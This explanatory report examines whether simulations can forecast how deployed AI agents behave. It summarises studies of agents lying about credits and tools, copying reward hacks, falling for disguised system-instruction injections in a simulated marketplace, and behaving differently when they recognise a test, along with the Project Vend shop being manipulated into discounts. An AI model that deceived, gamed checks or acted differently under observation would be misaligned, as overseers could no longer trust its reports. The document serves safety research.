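Online shops usually compare two designs with an A/B test, which shows each design to a random group of customers. *AgentA/B* (2025) replaces the customers with language models that have personas and use real websites. A program gives each model a description of the page, and the model decides what to click or type. Before any customer sees a design, thousands of these sessions can give an idea of how it will do. The paper presents the system as a complement to tests with real users.

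When a shop checks such a system against a live test, the difference between the designs is what matters. Suppose 4% of simulated customers buy with design A and 5% with design B, compared with 2.0% and 2.5% of real customers. The simulated sales are twice the real ones, but the simulation correctly predicts that B will sell 25% more. If 4.5% of real customers bought with either design, the simulated sales would be closer to the real ones, but the shop would switch to B without selling any more.

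A live A/B test can also miss strategic reactions. Suppose the refund shop gives its new agent to a random 5% of customers, and one of them posts a way to get a false claim paid. The trick fails for 19 out of 20 customers, so the post attracts little attention. Once the shop gives everyone the new agent, the trick works for everyone. A simulation could therefore match the live test and still predict too few false claims after the full release. The shop would learn more by switching all customers in one town to the new agent, because neighbours who share a tip would have the same agent.

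### How far these successes reach

The trials with people show that training on a simulated population can produce agents that work well with real people. But the task in these trials was much easier than the refund shop's. In the investment game, players only choose a number of coins from 0 to 10, so a few thousand people are enough to show most of what players do. A customer at the refund shop can write anything, send a fake photo or open another account.

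The way to take advantage of others was also known in advance, because players can keep all their coins under any planner, and records from old planners include people who did. The refund loophole, however, appears only with the new agent.

Players also had few chances to learn from one another. Zheng and colleagues told participants not to communicate, and the groups in the common-resource game could not talk. A player who found a weakness in the agent could show it to at most three others, while a customer using a released agent can post it online for thousands to see.

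The shop could still use the training methods. It could start with simulated customers who imitate real ones and let some of them learn by trial and error how to get false claims paid, as the workers in the AI Economist learned to avoid tax. It could then release the agent in one town, add the new conversations to the simulation, and retrain both the customers and the agent before releasing it more widely. Koster and colleagues also retrained their virtual players after each new set of human games, but they could collect a complete game in about half an hour. The shop would have to wait for tips to spread among customers, which could take months.

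## Populations of AI agents as test beds

The refund shop's customers may soon use AI assistants to complain for them. A customer tells an assistant to get the money back for a broken vase, and the assistant writes to the shop's agent. The shop can test its agent on such requests by renting the same language model that the assistant uses, so it doesn't need a model to imitate a person.

That removes one source of error, but the model is only part of an assistant. Its owner also gives it instructions, tools and incentives, and can change them at any time. The shop doesn't know the instructions or how many customers use each assistant.

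Data about people can't replace data about agents, because agents can react differently to the same information. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 GPT agents choose a road. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip sent nearly all of them onto one road. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. People given the same warning took the emptier road. Two other model families shifted in the same direction as GPT, but less completely.

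### Same models, different instructions

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) shows how much one line of instructions can change agents' behaviour. Five agents, each running a different small model, spend energy on every word they generate and earn it by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out of energy stops, unless another agent donates some. The agents were told to maximise either their own energy or the group's total, and both versions used the same five sets of questions. With the group goal, agents donated energy to revive others, sometimes shutting themselves down by doing so.

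Two assistants could differ just as much, even if both run on the same model, when one is told to settle a complaint fairly and the other to recover as much money as possible.

The way instructions are spread across a group can also matter. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared resources that could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt contained a number. In one arrangement, all nine agents saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. Across all 24 groups, the two arrangements used the same prompts.

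With the model Sol, 160 of 216 requests went to option A when agents in a group shared a number, and 158 did when their numbers differed. But groups with a shared number completed an average of 5.12 jobs, while groups with different numbers completed 7.25. Agents with identical prompts probably tended to make the same choice and get in each other's way.

### A market of 100 customers and 300 businesses

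In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which AI agents represent both buyers and sellers. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searches the listings, asks businesses questions, receives offers and pays for one. For example, it might look for a restaurant that serves flautas and has live music, without knowing at the start which restaurants offer both or at what price.

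The researchers measure each customer's gain as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the order. If a customer asks for flautas at a restaurant with live music, and flautas cost $10 on average, the right meal is worth $20. The customer gains $11 by paying $9 at a restaurant with live music and loses $8 by paying $8 at one without it. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

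Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and compared the agents with simple rules. One picks at random among businesses that sell the right items, and another picks the cheapest of them without checking for extras such as live music. The proprietary models beat both rules even when they had to write their own searches. When the search always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest welfare possible.

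The agents made worse choices when searches returned more results. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut consumer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but this didn't lead to better purchases.

In another set of trials, one business added dishonest text to its description, such as invented awards, made-up reviews, warnings that rivals would cause food poisoning, or text disguised as a system instruction to choose this business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. The invented awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

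All of these tricks were chosen in advance, and nobody kept rewriting a description until it fooled Sonnet 4.5. The trials therefore don't measure that model's exploitability, which is the most an opponent could gain from it by searching for tricks that work.

### The first offer wins

Bansal and colleagues found the largest distortion when several businesses made offers. Customers' agents chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers estimated the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in at least one case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

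Business owners who learned this would respond to it. Suppose three restaurants sell the same dish for $10, and whichever answers first gets 90% of the orders. One owner pays for a faster system and wins nearly every order. Since buyers' agents rarely wait for a second offer, the owner then raises the price to $12. The other two also buy faster systems and raise their prices to $12. None of the three is then faster than the others, and every customer pays 20% more.

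The simulated market can't show this happening because it was static and its agents did not have to learn from earlier sales. Bansal and colleagues name repeated trading as a natural next step. Their test did find the weakness that owners would exploit, but its welfare figures describe a market before owners have had time to exploit it.

### Five towns with the same rules

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) left agents together for much longer, running five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Everything else was the same at the start, including the agents' roles, their resources, more than 120 tools, and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could propose new rules and vote on them. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them.

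| Model | Alive at the end | Violence, theft and arson | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose fast until all had died | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | Rose, then levelled off | 12 |

The Claude town looks best by one measure of safety and worst by another. In a typical deception, an agent asked others for a credit and claimed to have none left, though the records showed that it had credits to spend. The count of lies excludes 11 that agents told as part of declared experiments. It is also a total rather than a rate, so it doesn't adjust for the fact that all ten Claude agents had 15 days in which to lie, whereas the Grok town died out within four.

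The mixed town was meant to test whether agents behave differently alongside agents that run on other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. For Gemini agents, the rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. Akkil and colleagues read this as a sign that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it.

The evidence is weak because there were so few agents. The mixed town had three Gemini agents, which broke the rules in 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6% of their actions. With that much variation between agents running the same model in the same town, a fall of about one percentage point in the average means little. The drop for Grok is much larger, but it is also based on three agents, and the town used for comparison lasted four days.

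### What a few runs can establish

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several" times and found that the overall outcome was consistent, but their figures come from a single run of each town. They make no statistical claim about which model is better.

Ten agents in one town react to one another, so a run with all ten counts as one test, not ten independent ones. The rule of three is too rough for a handful of runs, but the exact calculation behind it gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, on the chance that the next run goes wrong. That limit is 95% after one trouble-free run, 63% after three and 45% after five. It takes about 30 trouble-free runs to bring the limit below 10%. If a shop tests its refund agent five times with a population of customers' assistants and sees no trouble, the agent could still run into trouble in almost half of such populations.

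A few runs can be enough to reveal a large difference between models. Suppose one model's town survives in all five of its runs and another's dies out in all five. If the two towns were equally likely to survive, five survivals and five collapses would split this way, with all the survivals going to the first model, only once in 252 times. A single run is enough to show that an outcome is possible, as when ten Grok agents died out in four days under rules that forbade violence.

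### A shortcut that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents that can see each other's work may also copy each other's cheating. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

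When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record that listed each member's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Testing agents only on their own would have missed most of the cheating.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. When Vaid removed it, agents in teams with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases.

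The refund shop fears something similar. The automatic check, like the shop's agent, is a fixed decision-maker with a flaw, and the other agents learn what it accepts and exploit that. If the company behind a shopping assistant lets its assistants share a record of past claims, all of them could learn the trick from one false claim marked "paid".

Catching a cheat afterwards did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

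Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One agent was told to cheat. Over the next three rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30%, but it stayed at 12% where honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A simulated population of Opus 5.5 agents would therefore show no spread of cheating, while one of Luna agents would show a great deal. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

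### One assistant for everyone, or one each

Agents can do damage without cheating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The three settings were researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers who have to get their code changes into a release before a deadline, and a fully booked clinic with urgent patients. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result when the team's agents could message each other.

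| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

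The gap depended heavily on details outside the model. Adding three instructions, such as not to end a call before booking the patient, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate at the clinic from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's.

A fourth setting involved group meal orders and travel bookings in which one user had a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but the software delivered it in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues then repeated the failed runs, blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these repeats succeeded, compared with 46% when the failed runs were repeated without the block, so chance accounts for much of the recovery.

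A shop that wants to know how a population of AI assistants will respond to its agent has to simulate the message system, including its delays, as well as the assistants.

### Partners the agent has never met

The shop will also meet assistants that didn't exist when it ran its tests. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 scenarios to test how agents handle this kind of change. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the game but face new social situations, often with unfamiliar partners. An agent that has only learned the habits of its training partners should do badly.

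Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied the idea to language models in a public contest. Entrants all used the same model and wrote the program around it, including its memory. They could practise on published scenarios, which included haggling and choosing a pub with friends. The organisers then scored the agents on scenarios and partners that entrants had not seen.

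Each scenario had one of two modes. In "visitor" mode, one copy of the agent joins a group that mostly follows another strategy. In "resident" mode, most of the group are copies of the agent. A new shopping assistant is a visitor at launch and a resident once most customers use it. Some behaviour works only for a visitor. For example, an assistant that always waits for the other side to name a price does well with other strategies but can't agree a price with a copy of itself, because both wait.

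Agents in the contest had moderate success at negotiating but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Smith and colleagues based the partners' strategies on their own sense of common human behaviour, such as being stubborn or cooperating only if others do. They also chose scenarios in which cooperation is beneficial. The contest is therefore a better test of whether an agent can reach a fair deal with a stranger than of whether it can resist one who is looking for a loophole.

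### How champion Go programs lost

The board game Go shows how large that difference can be. KataGo became stronger than any human by playing a huge number of games against itself. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won almost every game, although it played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then captured the ring. Human players could learn to do this too.

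KataGo had hardly ever met such positions, because it trained against itself and never tried to create them. Its record in those games therefore didn't show how well it would handle them. Developers later trained the program on games of this kind, which helped against the original attack. But when researchers trained new opponents against the improved versions, those opponents again won most of their games.

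A refund agent that has handled a million simulated assistants without a loss is in a similar position. Training the agent on the last trick that worked closes that loophole, but the shop then has to train a new opponent to search for others.

### A live population on Moltbook

All these simulations can be checked against a live population of agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Owners run the agents on their own machines, and *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) argues that studying such a varied population can answer questions that simulation cannot.

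Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over 40 days. They contrast the site with Smallville, a simulated town where news of a party spread and some characters attended. On Moltbook, 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussion under their own posts. Only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human social networks.

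Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that Smallville's characters had goals and lasting memories, which Moltbook's agents lacked. That may well explain the contrast, but the two populations also ran on different models in different surroundings. To measure the transfer gap properly, researchers would need to put the same agents, with the same instructions, in both a simulation and the live network, which none of this work does.

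It would also be hard to do afterwards. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) notes that the archive of Moltbook data doesn't record which model each agent used. The population also changed quickly. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week around the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that.

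People also seem to have steered many of the agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) measured how regularly the agents posted, since an agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean, so an agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to measure, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests that a person intervened.

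The second figure may be too high. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 5 February, during the two weeks Li studied, Moltbook's instructions changed from a check every few hours to one every 30 minutes. An agent that followed each version in turn could look irregular without any human involvement.

Such changes could alter the whole population's behavior overnight, because agents fetched their instructions from Moltbook's server. When the site capped what new agents could do, their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After a redesign that told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. General advice had much less effect. The instructions had long recommended upvoting good posts, but agents mostly ignored this until it became a step in their checklist, and even then upvotes on comments rose only slightly. These are before-and-after comparisons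 with no control group, so other events may have contributed.

The agents seem to have learned little from one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback from other agents hardly changed what they wrote. Vaid's agents, by contrast, picked up a trick from a single example. One likely reason is that agents on Moltbook gained nothing from an upvote, while Vaid's agents were trying to get a solution accepted. A customer's assistant is trying to get a refund, so the shop should expect it to behave more like Vaid's agents.

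Even if an assistant never learns, a customer who reads about a loophole can add it to the assistant's instructions in a minute, and the company that makes a popular assistant could add it for every customer at once.

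## Forecasts and failures seen after release

Few developers have forecast how an agent would behave, released it, and published how the forecast turned out. OpenAI has done so for several versions of the model behind ChatGPT, using a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the results for models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

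### How Deployment Simulation works

The method gives old conversations to a new model:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for the language model that detects them, then count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
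5. After release, count the same misbehaviours in real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. GPT-5 labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned.

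This is a replay test that stops after one reply. Stopping there avoids the problem that later recorded messages might not fit the new model's replies, but it also means that no user reacts to the new model.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. One likely reason is that their random messages already came from all stages of a conversation, and every misbehaviour on the list can occur in a single reply. Simulating only one reply is a bigger problem for the refund shop. Its log may include a customer who asked for the same refund five times, but the log also contains the old agent's four refusals. A new agent that reads those refusals may well refuse again, even if it would have granted the refund at the second request.

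### Forecasts and results for GPT-5.4

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The published GPT-5.4 forecasts are the later ones. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

The table shows six of the 20 misbehaviours, chosen to include good and bad forecasts. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

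| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first forecast, that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, was accurate. The last forecast, on calculator hacking, was the worst of the 20. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the actual rate was 21 times the predicted one.

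Across the releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10, the forecast would typically have been about 15 or 7.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts got the direction of change right, and compared them with predictions from one of OpenAI's existing tests, a set of "challenging prompts" that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where the test predicted no change because no model had given an unsafe reply. When small changes were included, the simulation was right about 20 of 27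 and the prompts about 16.

### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible forecast would correlate well because some misbehaviours are about a hundred times as common as others in every release. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

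In the researchers' registered test, too, the simulation was no better overall than assuming unchanged rates. It was closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. Its advantage in the first group is partly due to selecting large changes, because a forecast of no change has to be wrong there. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

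A forecast that assumes unchanged rates, though, can never warn of a problem. A shop that assumed its new refund agent would do as well as the old one would be right most months, but it would have no warning of a month when the new agent did worse.

### Dividing up the error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product, or because people write different messages after release. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by rerunning GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release.

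Suppose the refund shop forecasts 10 wrongly paid claims per 1,000 and later counts 40. It then reruns the agent in the simulation on the new conversations and gets 20. The change in conversations therefore doubled the rate from 10 to 20. The rerun and the real count use the same conversations, so the second doubling, from 20 to 40, must come from something unrealistic in the simulation. In other cases, one error can raise the forecast while the other lowers it, so they partly cancel.

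For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mainly from the simulation. Without simulation error, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software than ChatGPT uses, which they have since corrected.

The factor of 2.5 is a rare measurement of how much people's messages change when a new model arrives, including any changes the model itself causes. It suggests that last month's conversations can be a tolerable approximation of those the new model will have.

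The conditions were favourable, however. The real conversations came from one to three weeks after release, so tricks had little time to spread. GPT-5.4 also resembled its predecessor in many ways, and most people who chat with a model gain nothing from knowing its weaknesses. OpenAI says a major concern is that users may adapt to what a new model can do.

Rates also change while the model stays the same. They typically varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations may be the best to sample. This would also apply to the refund shop, where last week's conversations are more likely to include the latest trick.

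### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a set of a million simulated conversations. OpenAI therefore continues to use tests designed to provoke severe failures.

The search for unknown misbehaviours would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the whole period, and it was fairly common, so this result doesn't show that the search would find a rarer one.

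Old conversations also don't contain anyone using or trying to misuse a model's new abilities, such as a new tool. The refund shop's log has the same gap if its old agent never paid a refund without a photo.

### Simulating the agent's tools

If an unreleased refund agent makes real payments during a test, it could cause the losses the test is meant to forecast. But the agent still needs a response when it looks up an order or issues a payment, and a poorly simulated response can change what it does next.

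Williams and colleagues tackled this with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 continued the sessions, while GPT-5.4 made up the response to each tool call. To help it, the researchers supplied:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, where it could run some commands for real
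- a database of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated sessions to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't distinguish the two.

The researchers also compared rates of misbehaviour, because looking real isn't enough, as simulated customers have shown. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as it had in the real ones. Reproducing a model's past behaviour is an easier test than forecasting a new model's, because a model that repeats its own earlier commands can receive the recorded results. A new model that works differently will depend more on invented results, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original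 session then helps less.

### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has private conversations to replay, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two of the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They sampled about 100,000 of these, had five OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of 19 misbehaviours in those replies with the rates in real use.

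The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main paper, which covers three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions made with WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

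The forecasts were least accurate for misbehaviour linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Forecast errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as for other misbehaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, so they provide little evidence about long tasks. A refund shop without its own records could use another shop's in the same way, but it would learn least about the parts of its agent's job that differ from the other shop's.

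Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by their behaviour on WildChat and compared this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This might mean that everyday conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as making things up largely determine both rankings.

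### When the agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI agent's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The mathematical limit on the transfer gap assumed that the agent treats the same customer the same way in simulation and after release. That assumption may fail if, for example, the agent notices that the order database is fake.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it was a test. Two monitors checked the model's written reasoning, one for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and the other for any thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it.

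| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The model recognised 98.9% to 100% of the ordinary tests, including those in mathematics and programming, as tests. Most were recognisable from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

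Simulated customers look less real than replayed conversations, which people wrote. A classifier can spot the simulated customers in τ²-bench, so a capable agent could probably learn to recognise them too.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding came from Neo Research and covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

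Reading a model's reasoning may become a less reliable way to detect such failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests of models before release and reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Deployment Simulation also depends on reading a model's reasoning. For example, it counts a statement as a fabricated fact if the model's reasoning indicates that it is untrue.

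### Does awareness change behaviour?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. It looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. The usual fear is the opposite, that a model behaves well in a test and badly after release.

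Telling the models that they were in a test did not significantly change their success rate, but telling them the test's purpose had a large effect. Success rose when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was wrong. A model that misreads a test's purpose may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to how it treats real users.

In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt said it was being tested. The programmer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the model a task that it could cheat on by taking a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative.

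The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's line also hinted at the test's purpose. A refund agent with a fivefold difference like Fable 5.2's might pay 7% of false claims in a test it recognised and 34% after release.

Developers don't yet publish enough to correct for this. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being in a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, so the shop would not know whether to adjust its test results up or down.

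### A simulated vending business and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI for safety, built Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business. Some models have built up substantial wealth over a simulated year, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). In the original version, a formula decides how many items customers buy based on factors such as price and season, so customers can stop buying if the price is too high but can't argue about it.

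In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic tried a similar business with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the trial into its second phase. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its instructions told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

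The customers, mostly Anthropic employees, immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused requests for dangerous or sensitive items but bargained badly. Customers talked it into many discount codes, and other people then used those discounts to get lower prices. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

The cubes began as one employee's joke, which started a trend for metal objects. Claudius bought many of these objects and priced them without checking what they had cost, causing the steepest fall in the shop's value.

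One employee asked Claudius why it gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius said this was a good point and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

It also made mistakes without being manipulated. It turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Around 1 April it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. Anthropic doesn't know exactly what triggered this.

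### New staff and new tricks

In the second phase, Anthropic moved the shop to Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5, and gave it better tools. Claudius could now always see what an item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive.

Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each forfeiting the full sale price. Cash rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks Cash missed the same problems as Claudius because both ran on the same model. A simulated refund shop where one model plays both the agent and the customers could have a similar weakness, since the customers may not think of a trick that would fool the agent.

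The business started to make money, and weekly losses became rare. IntuitionLabs notes that the new model, tools, instructions and roles were introduced together, so nobody can tell which helped. The customers' behavior had changed too. Anthropic reports that employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts and had moved on to other tricks.

One employee asked to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Both agents were keen until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed without evidence that an entire part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted the claim and soon announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business.

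As the tricks slowed down, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found creative ways to get free goods. So the tricks had slowed partly because customers in Anthropic's office got bored, and a new group of customers could start them again.

### What the simulation lacked

The real and simulated businesses differed in too many ways to calculate a transfer gap. But the real customers' behaviour shows what a formula based on price and season leaves out:

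| What real customers did | What a simulation would need |
|---|---|
| Talked the agent into discounts | Customers who can write to the agent |
| Used other people's discounts to lower their own prices | Customers who learn what others got |
| Ordered metal cubes after a colleague's joke | Fashions that spread |
| Proposed an illegal contract | Customers who can invent new kinds of deal |
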